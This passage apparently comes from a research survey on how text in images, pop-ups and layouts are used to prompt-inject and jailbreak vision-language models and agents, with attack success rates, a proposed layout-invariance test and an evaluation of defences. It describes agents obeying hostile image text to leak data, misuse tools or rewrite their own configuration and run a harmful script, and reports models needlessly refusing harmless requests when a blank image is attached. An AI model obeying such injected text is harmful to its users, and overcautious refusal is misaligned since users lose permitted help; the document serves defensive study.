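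Attacks that only added text to the pictures succeeded in 45% of cases on GPT-4o, 37% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31% on Claude 3 Opus. When the attacker could also change the text description of the page, the rates rose to 68%, 54% and 52%. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all three runs. Their software adjusted the text's position, size, colour and transparency together, balancing how legible it was to other models against how visibly it changed the picture, so these rates don't show which property mattered most. When Cheng and colleagues varied such properties separately, size and opacity had more consistent effects than position.

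Pop-ups give an attacker more room. Zhang and colleagues put them in front of agents using five models from 2024. On average, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. Some agents received only a screenshot, while others received a screenshot with numbered items and a text list of those items. The researchers then varied the pop-up:

| Pop-up | GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, screenshot only | GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, numbered items | GPT-4o, web, numbered items |
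|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the user's task | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Refers to a guess at the task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Warns of a virus | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Refers to the task, half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Blank | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The blank pop-ups show that the words, rather than the box, attracted the clicks. The pop-up's size hardly mattered, presumably because the text remained legible. The highest rates require the attacker to know what the user asked for, which would be unusual in practice. For agents given numbered items, part of the effect came from hostile text in the accompanying list. Removing that text but keeping the visible pop-up lowered the rate from 91.8% to 68.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 62.1% to 42.9% for GPT-4o.

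A low click rate per step can still be dangerous. In one test with extra safety instructions, GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-up in 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks.

### Results on 2026 models

Plain commands in images are much less effective on some newer models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 questions about scanned documents and added a line of text to each image. The text was meant to make the model reveal private data from its instructions or call a software tool with the exact details the attacker chose.

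| Model | Tool call, plain command | Tool call, tuned text | Private data, plain command | Private data, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 0% | 99% |

The tuned text specified how the response should begin instead of stating the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a command in a document as part of the document's content. A model can follow a request about its opening words and still answer the user's question, so the two conflict less directly.

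An automated search also helped the attacks succeed by rewording the text, using up to 1,600 queries for each case. Without that search, wording collected from earlier successes worked for 6% of tool calls on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but 75% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who can't query the victim's model may still succeed, because images tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

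Placement had a large effect on two of the models. Moving the text away from the top of the image cut success on tool calls to 1–18% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0–14% for GPT-5.5. Text that nearly matched the page's colour never worked on either model, but succeeded 77% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison of positions may favour the top because the search had tuned the wording for text placed there.

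These tests put the image in the user's message. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker when a tool returns the image, because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

Developers' figures also depend on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

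If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 95% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁵), and almost all within 200. The measured rate of 78.6% suggests that every attempt failed on some test cases, while others were easy to attack.

Later Claude models did better on other tests. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, which faced up to 200 attempts on a different test. They also cover prompt injection in general, so they don't show how well the models resist text in images.

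### Limiting what text in an image can authorise

An agent doesn't have to recognise a particular sign or pop-up if writing in images can't authorise anything. One way to approach this is to tell the model to treat all such writing as data, which it may read and summarise but not obey. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of this instruction against their tuned images:

| Added instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
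|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Treat writing in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Use tools only when the user's request requires it | 46% | 8% | 18% |

The researchers had tuned the images without these instructions, so an attacker who tuned images to overcome them would probably do better. Such an instruction applies equally to a banner, a poster and a comic, but it works only if the model follows it. In the earlier pop-up tests, telling GPT-4 Turbo to ignore pop-ups didn't help at all.

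The rule also prevents some useful behaviour. A user may want an agent to follow a checklist in a screenshot, and a car has to respond to a worker holding a stop sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that a household device could accept commands only from known people, but a car on a public street can't authenticate everyone who might give it a legitimate instruction. They argue that the agent must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. A partial solution would be to let signs make a car more cautious but never less. An attacker could still use a sign to stop the car, but not to send it into a crowded crossing.

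Software can also require the user's confirmation before a consequential action, as Trail of Bits recommends for text that appears after resizing. This check applies to the proposed payment, deletion or transfer of data, so the layout of the text that prompted it doesn't matter. However, the user has to be available and attentive, and when requests are frequent, it is tempting to approve them without reading. Confirmation also gives little protection against false information. If text in a picture has led the agent to report the wrong email address, the user may approve a message to that address.

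A moving robot often can't wait for a person. Han and colleagues suggest countering slowdown attacks by limiting the time and tokens the model can use, then switching to a simpler, safe policy. The limit works without identifying the sign, but it will sometimes cut off reasoning the robot needed.

Restricting permissions protects the user even if an attack fully persuades the model. Chen and colleagues showed why this matters with OpenClaw, an agent they connected to the chat service Discord. In a simulated version, a stranger in the channel tried to make the agent rewrite one of its configuration files, which it loads as trusted instructions every time it starts. The agent's instructions already warned it not to obey outside content. Hostile messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a tuned image raised the success rates to 90% and 100%,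 respectively.

The researchers then used one such image against a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed the file and, after a later message, downloaded and ran a harmful script. If the agent hadn't had permission to write to its configuration files, a stranger's image couldn't have become a lasting instruction. Similarly, preventing an agent from running commands or sending data elsewhere would stop it from leaking WiFi passwords, but would also stop it from doing many of the jobs people use agents for.

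## How to test whether refusal depends on layout

Most of the studies described so far changed the wording, the task or the presence of an image along with the layout. To test layout alone, researchers first have to define what should stay the same when the layout changes.

### Layout-invariant safety

Let r be a request and L(r) a set of layouts that all leave the request readable and keep its meaning. Let R(r, ℓ) be 1 if the model refuses the request in layout ℓ and 0 if it answers. The model's safety is layout-invariant for that request if

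R(r, ℓ) = R(r, m) for every pair of layouts ℓ and m in L(r).

Two measures show how far a model falls short of this. The average difference, D, is the chance that two different layouts, picked at random, lead to different decisions on the same request. The worst case, W, is the share of requests for which at least one pair of layouts leads to different decisions:

D = average over requests and pairs of layouts of |R(r, ℓ) − R(r, m)|

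W = average over requests of the largest |R(r, ℓ) − R(r, m)|.

W can never be smaller than D. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, used a similar pair of measures for image classifiers. At the largest shift they tested, nine pixels, a random shift changed an OpenCLIP-based classifier's label for 9.5% of images, and at least one of the allowed shifts changed it for 34.8%.

The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 harmful requests in ten layouts.

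| Model | Refusal rate in each layout | Average difference (D) | Worst case (W) | Requests answered in at least one layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers every request in one layout out of ten | 90% | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| B: answers 40 requests in five layouts, refuses the rest | 80% | 22% | 40% | 40 |
| C: answers the same 10 requests in every layout | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

Model A does slightly better than Model B on the average difference but much worse on the worst case. Model A's refusal rate is the same in every layout, so comparing those rates would not reveal a problem. But an attacker who tried all ten layouts would get an answer to every request. Model C is perfectly invariant but still answers ten harmful requests. A model that answered everything would also be invariant, so testers also need to report how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

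*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of two models with the same average score but different worst cases. The benchmark presents 972 harmful requests in 24 combinations of text, images, video and sound. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had an average safety score of 0.78 out of 1, but in its worst combination Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 in its own. Each of these scores is an average over many requests, so it can hide changes in individual decisions, as the refusal rates do for Model A.

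Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to W for typed requests in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in their original wording and in four other forms, such as a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 14.9% of the originals and on 6.5% to 14.3% of the requests in each of the other forms, but 27.8% of the requests got harmful help in at least one of the five forms.

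Some of these changes might have happened without any rewording, so Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times each. Repetition produced no new harmful answers, while the reworded forms had produced them on 6.2% and 9.2% of requests. The studies of grids and comics that counted the best of several attempts lack this comparison. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap was largest.

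### Which layouts belong in the set

The request must stay the same across every layout in the set, but moving panels often changes the meaning. If a comic shows someone falling ill and then taking tablets, swapping the panels turns a treatment into a possible poisoning. Moving a label on a chart can change which company is shown making a loss. If a warning sign has a cross beside one way of lifting a box and a tick beside another, swapping the marks would recommend the dangerous way. A model should change its answer in these cases.

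*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the opposite mistake, in which an image classifier gives the same answer after a change that alters the correct label. A model that had learned to ignore layout could misread comics and charts in the same way. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) list layout, font and language as noise that an encoder should learn to ignore. This is reasonable for the images they tested, which mostly show a single written instruction, but not for images in which the order of the parts carries meaning.

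The safest layouts to compare are therefore those where order doesn't matter or is explicit. Testers could move one sentence around a page, number the panels of a grid, or ask about one picture among several unrelated ones. They could then ask people who don't know the purpose of the test what request each image contains, and drop any layout that people interpret differently.

Automatic checks can help find changes of meaning in large test sets. Pan and colleagues had two models judge whether each generated picture still matched the original phrase, and only 80.6% passed both on the first attempt. Zhou and colleagues had a model check whether each reworded request kept its intent. When they excluded the requests that failed this check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate of harmful help fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes of meaning explained little of their result.

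### Checking that the model understood

A model that can't read a request won't give harmful help with it, so without a comprehension check, its failure to read an image would count as a safe response. In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues excluded misunderstood requests from one of their attack success rates. Pan and colleagues asked each model a separate, harmless question about what each input showed, then excluded misunderstood requests when measuring both refusal and attack success.

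This correction isn't enough for comparing two layouts, because the model may understand different requests in each. If small text leaves only short requests readable, and short requests are blunter, the refusal rate could rise only because the sample has changed. Comprehension-matched testing avoids this by comparing the layouts only on requests the model understood in both. Testers should still report the results for all requests.

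In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same documents, containing hidden commands, as text and as page images. They separately analyzed the 46 documents for which the model answered an ordinary question perfectly in both forms. On these, it obeyed a hidden command to add a marker to its answer 72.39% of the time in text and 3.37% of the time in images. The model could evidently read the pages, though it might still have missed the command.

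They also tested whether models had read the commands. When page images contained commands to add a marker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied out 91% of them but obeyed only 38%. When the user gave it permission to follow the instructions in the same images, it obeyed all of them. Most of its earlier failures to obey therefore weren't caused by an inability to read the commands.

A copying test can also underestimate comprehension. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out a command to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. In 89 of 90 text documents, the model obeyed the command instead of copying it. Similarly, a model might refuse to copy a harmful request that it had read perfectly. If testers counted that refusal as a misunderstanding, they would exclude some of the cases in which refusal worked.

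Testers can partly avoid this problem by using a harmless request of the same length, layout and font. If the model reads it correctly, the layout is probably legible, but the model could still misread the few words that make the harmful request harmful. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Qwen3.6-plus transcribed 99.9% of all words in page images correctly but only 98.5% of the critical ones, and Grok 4.3 added two zeros to a bank account number. Adding a multiple-choice question about the subject of the harmful request would therefore help, because a model may be more willing to answer it than to copy the request.

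### The effect of a blank image

The cleanest test so far is in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, where Zhang and colleagues sent the same typed requests with and without a blank white image. The image file was identical each time, so it couldn't contain information about any particular request, and the model didn't have to read anything in it.

They used 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline requests that sound harmful but aren't, and 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results without and then with the blank image:

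| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Attack success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The borderline requests in this test covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken them from the start of a file sorted by topic. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests spread over ten topics. Refusal rose by 52.3 percentage points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 34.7 for Flash-Lite, compared with 51, 34 and 23 points in the first test.

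Attack success also fell on these three models, so the extra caution prevented some harm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 1% of requests are harmful and the rest are harmless but borderline, a harmful answer from Claude would have to be about 280 times as bad as a needless refusal for the extra caution to be worthwhile (99 × 51/18). The figure would be much lower for ordinary traffic, because Claude refused no more neutral requests with the image than without it.

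The researchers then tested several explanations:

- **Size and colour.** A white square 1,536 pixels wide made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 16 points more borderline requests than one 256 pixels wide. On Flash-Lite, a black square led to 22 points more refusal than a white one of the same size. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate varied by only 8 points across ten images of different sizes, colours and content.
- **Number of tokens.** A larger image adds more tokens, so the researchers padded the typed request with irrelevant text to match. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of borderline requests with no padding, 54% with 2,310 extra text tokens and 86% with an image of 2,306 tokens.
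- **An instruction to ignore the image.** This lowered refusal only from 64% to 52% for Claude, from 43% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to 28% for Flash-Lite. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it raised refusal from 14% to 47%. That model also refused more when told to disregard any attached file and no file was attached, so it seems to have reacted to the instruction itself.
- **Hidden filters.** The researchers ran open models on their own servers with no moderation software. The blank image still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. Gemma 3 12B showed the same 7-point rise on their servers and on a commercial host.

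The effect therefore doesn't require a company's filter, though one might contribute to it on the closed models. Open models also react differently from one another. InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B showed no significant rise in refusal of borderline requests. The blank image raised attack success from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may attach images to risky requests more often than to other requests, in which case some extra caution could be reasonable. They didn't test natural photographs, and each colour result comes from a single file. They chose Qwen3-VL-8B for further tests because it showed the largest effect among five open models, although the effect recurred when they measured it again.

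The study tests the presence of an image and simple properties such as size and colour. It doesn't test panel arrangement, because every request was typed and no image had panels. A layout test should still include the study's blank-image condition as a baseline.

### Paired testing

Zhang and colleagues used the same requests in each condition, so they could compare the model's decisions request by request. McNemar's test does this by ignoring the requests that got the same decision both times and checking whether the rest changed more often in one direction than the other.

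In the comparison between padded text and the largest blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 33 requests with the text but refused them with the image. It did the reverse on one request and made the same decision on the other 66. If the form of the padding made no difference, each of the 34 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 2³⁴ possible sequences of 34 tosses. One has no heads and 34 have exactly one, so the chance of at most one head is 35/2³⁴. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives

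p = 2 × 35 / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.0000000041,

or about 4.1 in a billion.

The same arithmetic makes small effects hard to establish. The blank image stopped five harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini and caused none, which gives p = 2/2⁵ = 0.063. For Flash-Lite it stopped six and caused none, which gives p = 2/2⁶ = 0.031. A test therefore needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

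Testing many layouts requires a stricter threshold, because some will appear to matter by chance. With Holm's correction, the smallest of 20 p-values must be at most 0.05/20, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. If all the changes are in one direction, at least ten are needed to meet the first threshold. Zhou and colleagues applied this correction to 20 comparisons, and six remained significant. In most of those six, the other form reduced harmful answers.

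McNemar's test can also miss instability that has no overall direction. Adding 2,310 tokens of text changed Qwen3-VL-8B's decision on 16 of 100 requests, eight in each direction, so the refusal rate stayed at 54% and the p-value was 1. Some of those changes may have been random, since the model's refusal rate with no image varied between 51% and 54% across three runs. A layout test therefore needs D and W as well as McNemar's test. It also needs repeated runs with the same layout to measure how often decisions change anyway.

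### The missing experiment

Existing benchmarks include parts of the design this test needs. *DUAL-Bench* pairs 1,200 harmful instructions written as images with harmless versions, and tests five variations of each, including rotation, smaller writing and a noisy background. The noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the harmful versions from 70% to 82%. But none of the variations moved panels, and the model only had to describe the image, so a refusal counted as over-refusal.

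*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) varies the viewpoint and appearance of its pictures but deliberately keeps their layout. *CSR-Bench* (2026) compares each image-and-text request with a text-only version, which a model writes by merging the picture and the question into a new sentence. A change in refusal could therefore come from the new wording.

An experiment on layout could use plain harmful requests, without jailbreak wording, and write exactly the same words in every image. It would need these conditions:

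| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Typed request, no image | The typed baseline |
| Typed request with a blank image | The effect of attaching an image |
| Request written in one block | The effect of putting the words in an image |
| The same words in nine other readable layouts | The effect of layout |
| The one-block image, sent nine more times | Random variation |

The image size, font size and typed instruction would stay the same across all written versions. The writing would have to be large enough for the model to read easily, since attack success in the Cisco tests rose with font size until about 10 to 12 pixels. The typed instruction would ask the model to respond to the request in the image, because asking for a description would not test whether the model refuses that request.

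Each harmful request would be paired with a harmless one on the same topic, with as few words changed as possible, and both would be tested in every condition. If a layout made the model refuse more of both, it would have made the model more cautious but no better at recognising harm. Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell these two effects apart because their harmless requests weren't matched to the harmful ones.

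With 300 pairs and 21 versions of each request, the test would need 12,600 responses per model, plus the comprehension questions. This is manageable, since *DUAL-Bench* already contains 14,400 images. The same judge would have to grade every response with the same instructions and without seeing the layout. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the judge's prompt moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses from 13.3% to 37.5%.

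The main result would compare the ten layouts with ten attempts using the one-block image, counting only requests that the model understood in every layout. Suppose that for 30% of requests, the model gives harmful help in at least one layout. If ten attempts with the one-block image produce harmful help for 28% of requests, rearranging the image adds little to an attacker's chances. If they produce it for only 12%, the layout itself is weakening refusal.

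## What defences achieve, and whether layout-invariant safety is possible

A developer can try to remove the effect of layout by cleaning the image before the model reads it, adjusting the model's internal processing, or checking its answer. Ye and colleagues sort defences in a similar way, with a separate category for changes to training. Most published tests measure whether a defence stops particular attacks, which is easier than making refusal independent of layout. The most useful evidence therefore comes from testing a defence on attacks it wasn't designed for.

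### Turning the image into text

If a model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful images, software can turn the image into text and let the model decide from the text whether to refuse. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this defence, ECSO, in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. The model first answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it isn't, the user receives that answer. If it is, the model describes the image with the user's question in mind, then answers again from the question and the description, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless.

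On eight topics from MM-SafetyBench, with the key phrase written in the image, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3%. (The paper prints a starting average of 31.7%, but its figures for the eight topics average 48.1%.) On three sets of ordinary questions, five models wrongly judged between 0% and 4.59% of their answers harmful. These mistakes matter little, because the model still answers from the description of the image. However, results on ordinary questions don't show what happens with harmless questions on sensitive topics.

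A text description of an image can leave out how its contents are arranged. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the question depended on where two elephants stood. A description written with the question in mind gave their positions and led to the right answer, while a general caption omitted the positions and led to a wrong one. The same error could affect a safety decision that depends on which panel comes first.

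ECSO did less well on FigStep, an attack outside its main tests. In *GuardAlign*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers only from 58.6% to 37.4%. When the typed instruction also told the model to begin by agreeing, the rate fell from 62.0% to 59.0%. ECSO reuses the typed instruction in its last step, which may be why it had little effect on that version.

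Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested ECSO on newer models, using harmful typed requests disguised as code or formal logic. With the code disguise and no image, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave harmful help 83% of the time with or without ECSO. Attaching an unrelated image to the same requests cut the rate with ECSO to 10%, and a blank image cut it to 14%. They suggest that ECSO takes a different path when an image is present. They ran ECSO themselves, so they should be able to check this in its code.

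They also tested an attacker who knew about the description step and supplied an image designed to insert an instruction into the description. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate across 50 requests from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without any defence. Most of the 12 successes were incomplete code, which the judge probably overcounted. The unrelated image also increased refusals of harmless requests, as in the earlier blank-image tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 3% of them without the image, 62% with it, and 63% with both the image and ECSO.

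A simpler method is to tell the model to copy out the text in the image, judge the copy and only then respond. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* on 770 harmful role-play requests, written in images at nine resolutions. Attacks worked best at intermediate resolutions, where the models could still read most of the text. At the resolution where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most vulnerable, 42.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0% for typed requests. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the equivalent figures were 67.4% and 31.4%.

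The Claude result is the opposite of Cisco's, in which typed prompts worked better. The two studies used different prompts, and the role-play mattered a great deal here. Without it, Qwen3-VL complied with 0% of typed requests, 3.1% of requests in clear images and 11.7% of requests in degraded images. This suggests that poor image quality can also make plain requests more successful, though the effect is much smaller.

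Having the model copy and judge the text in an image before answering cut attack success on Qwen3-VL-235B from 67.4% to 4%. With this method, three models refused none of 300 harmless document questions and gave better answers, but their responses were about twice as long. Song and colleagues didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about the copying step.

A separate text-recognition tool may not be a good substitute for the model's transcription. On the degraded images, one tool read 67.7% of characters correctly, while Qwen3-VL-235B read 96.5%. A filter that relied on the tool could miss instructions that the model then follows. The model's transcription can also be incomplete, since İncidelen and colleagues found that current models read only one of two phrases in the same space. *DefenSee* (2025), a successor to ECSO, reduces this risk by describing the main objects and the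 text separately and adding the output of a text-recognition tool.

Even a perfect transcript may not be safe. Transcribing a comic would produce something like the typed stories that Tan and colleagues tested, which worked about as well as the comics as attacks on two of three models. The model would then treat the comic and the typed story alike by answering both.

The transcript also has to show which part of the image the user is asking about. *COMIC* (2026) criticises most defences for judging safety without first identifying the visual element the model is about to act on. If a user points to one panel of a grid, a full transcript could lead the model to refuse because of a different panel.

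### Comparing several copies

Software can make several altered copies of an image and compare the model's answers, instead of looking for one reliable form of the image. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with eight copies, rotating them, blurring them or reducing their colours. It turns each answer into a vector and flags the input if the answers differ too much in meaning. The idea is that small changes will break an attack in some copies, while an ordinary question will get much the same answer each time.

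In a test on MiniGPT-4, JailGuard caught 353 of 400 successful attacks (88.25%). Attacks made up 74.00% of everything it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 124 of the 600 harmless inputs, or 21%. Zhang and colleagues tuned JailGuard on 70% of the same dataset, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new inputs. They also tested it against attackers who knew about the defence, but only with typed prompts, and its accuracy fell by up to 6 points.

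Disagreement among a model's answers is an imperfect sign of an attack. A request for name suggestions gets a different answer every time, which can trigger a false alarm. If the model answers a harmful request in every copy, there is no disagreement to detect.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, which blacks out random pixels in multiple copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. It cut the success rate of attacks using small, computer-optimised patterns to at most 5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Patterns optimised to survive this masking also did poorly. The method's guarantee assumes that losing some pixels breaks the attack, but large letters remain legible with many pixels missing. Random masking barely affected the hidden text in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

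Whether voting helps depends on whether the copies fail together. Suppose that the model misses a harmful request in each of five copies 30% of the time. A majority vote fails if at least three copies miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16.3%.

If the copies always fail together, the vote fails 30% of the time and the extra four copies are useless.

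Majority voting can raise the miss rate. Suppose the model never misses a request in the easier half of the requests but misses each one in the harder half 60% of the time. Its average miss rate is 30%, but a majority vote misses 68.3% of the harder half, or 34.1% of all requests.

Layout errors are likely to be correlated because the same model reads every copy. If it wasn't trained to recognise a particular request as harmful, moving the words won't help. The small effect of grid shape in the tests by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation, although similar averages don't prove that the same requests succeeded each time. The comics give more direct evidence, since the five types together succeeded against GPT-5.1 less often than they would have if their successes were independent.

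If misses are independent, refusing whenever any copy triggers a refusal would lower the miss rate to 0.24% (0.3⁵). But if the model wrongly refuses a harmless request in 5% of copies, also independently, this rule would refuse 22.6% of harmless requests (1 − 0.95⁵), while a majority vote would refuse about 0.1%. The copies also have to keep the meaning of the image. Swapping comic panels could change the request, and replacing words, as Lu and colleagues do in QuISE to stop misleading labels, could remove the request.

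### Training on varied images

Training could teach a model to recognise the same request in many layouts, which would avoid extra processing for every image. The developer pairs harmful and harmless images with the desired responses and trains the model on them. VLGuard, an early dataset of this kind, has about 3,000 examples. SPA-VL has 93,300 training examples, each pairing a preferred response with a worse one.

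Such training can prevent many unsafe answers with a modest loss of capability. Zhu and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on SPA-VL from 46.04% to 12.96%, while its TextVQA score fell only from 58.20 to 57.80. A less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered the TextVQA score to 55.99 when the developer applied it after the original training, but only to 57.88 when the developer mixed the safety examples with other training data.

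The training examples can come from a transcription defence. Gou and colleagues replaced VLGuard's responses with ones generated by ECSO, and the resulting model was safer than one trained on the originals. Using ECSO itself was safer still in most categories, but the trained model didn't need ECSO's extra steps.

None of these results separates layouts the model saw in training from new ones. *COSMO-RL* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-72B on harmful prompts with synonyms, reordered words and restructured sentences, which might help with new wording. For images, it picks out the elements related to the question, but neither step rearranges the picture.

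Training for layout invariance could include an explicit penalty for inconsistency:

total loss = ordinary safety loss + λD,

where D is the average difference in refusal between layouts of the same request, and λ sets how much consistency matters. (Refusal would have to enter as a probability, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.) A model could bring D to zero by refusing everything, so the training would need a matched harmless request in every layout.

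The developer could then train on pages and grids and test on comics. A model that had learned only to associate black text on a white background with harm would fail this test, or refuse harmless comics. The results on new layouts matter most, because an attacker who knew which layouts the training covered would start with the ones it left out.

### Changing the input or activations at run time

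Developers can also intervene while the model processes an image, without changing its weights. The simplest way is to add an instruction, as AdaShield does. AdaShield worked against harmful comics but made some models refuse nearly all harmless ones.

An added instruction may work only on typed requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested SAGE, which tells the model to check each request for harm in two stages. For harmful requests disguised as set theory, SAGE cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 54% to 4% when the requests were typed, but only from 34% to 33% when they were in images. The format still mattered in this case, but with SAGE, images succeeded more often than typed requests instead of less often.

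GuardAlign, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes both the image and the model's attention. It uses CLIP to compare parts of the image with written descriptions of unsafe content. For image part m and description n, the cost of a match is

C(m, n) = 1 − cos(xₘ, zₙ),

where xₘ and zₙ are their vectors. A method called optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match all the parts with the descriptions. The software blacks out parts with low scores, adds a short safety message to the prompt and strengthens the model's attention to that message in its middle layers.

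| Model | Unsafe answers on FigStep | FigStep with an instruction to agree |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.6% → 3.4% | 62.0% → 15.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.6% → 14.3% | 66.4% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 49.4% → 17.6% | 63.4% → 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 41.6% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.0% |

The size of the gain depends on how attack success is measured. Zhu and colleagues counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and by that measure the success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep fell from 86.4% to 25.4%. Scores on ordinary questions rose slightly, but those questions provide little evidence about over-refusal.

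Zhu and colleagues also try to prove that optimal transport never makes more errors than adding up the similarities, but the proof fails because it compares upper bounds on the two error rates instead of the rates themselves. Under the proof's own assumptions, if every description is equally informative, weighting them unequally makes the score noisier and less reliable.

Developers without access to a model's attention can use only GuardAlign's image filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, the filter raised the safety score only from 7.36 to 7.41 on SPA-VL and from 7.15 to 7.28 on MM-SafetyBench. GuardAlign did well in tests against attackers who adapted to it, but those attacks used pixel noise and didn't rearrange the image. When harm comes from how several innocent panels combine, no single part looks unsafe. Blacking out parts of an image could also remove words that a reader needs.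 Dyslexify, which switches off the attention heads a model uses to read text, has a similar drawback.

Interventions inside the model have to act at the right layer. Song and colleagues trained probes on typed text to detect harmful requests at each layer, then applied them to images. The probes detected clear written requests in early layers but degraded ones only in later layers. Song and colleagues attribute the delay to the difficulty of reading degraded text, though the probes show only where the information appears, not why. Whatever the cause, a safeguard that checks only an early layer could miss a request that becomes detectable later.

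Some newer attacks combine these weaknesses. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026) found that existing defences made typographic attacks on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 succeed less often but didn't stop them all.

### Checking the answer

A harmful answer is usually harmful whatever the image looked like, so a filter that reads only the answer doesn't have to recognise the request in a grid, a comic or a blurred page. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate safety model, classifies both requests and responses, according to *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026).

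Models can be better at judging whether answers are safe than at giving safe ones. Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same model classified over 95% of them correctly, and showing it the image made little difference. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues applied ECSO's detector to requests rather than answers in the *JailGuard* tests, it caught only 34% of image attacks.

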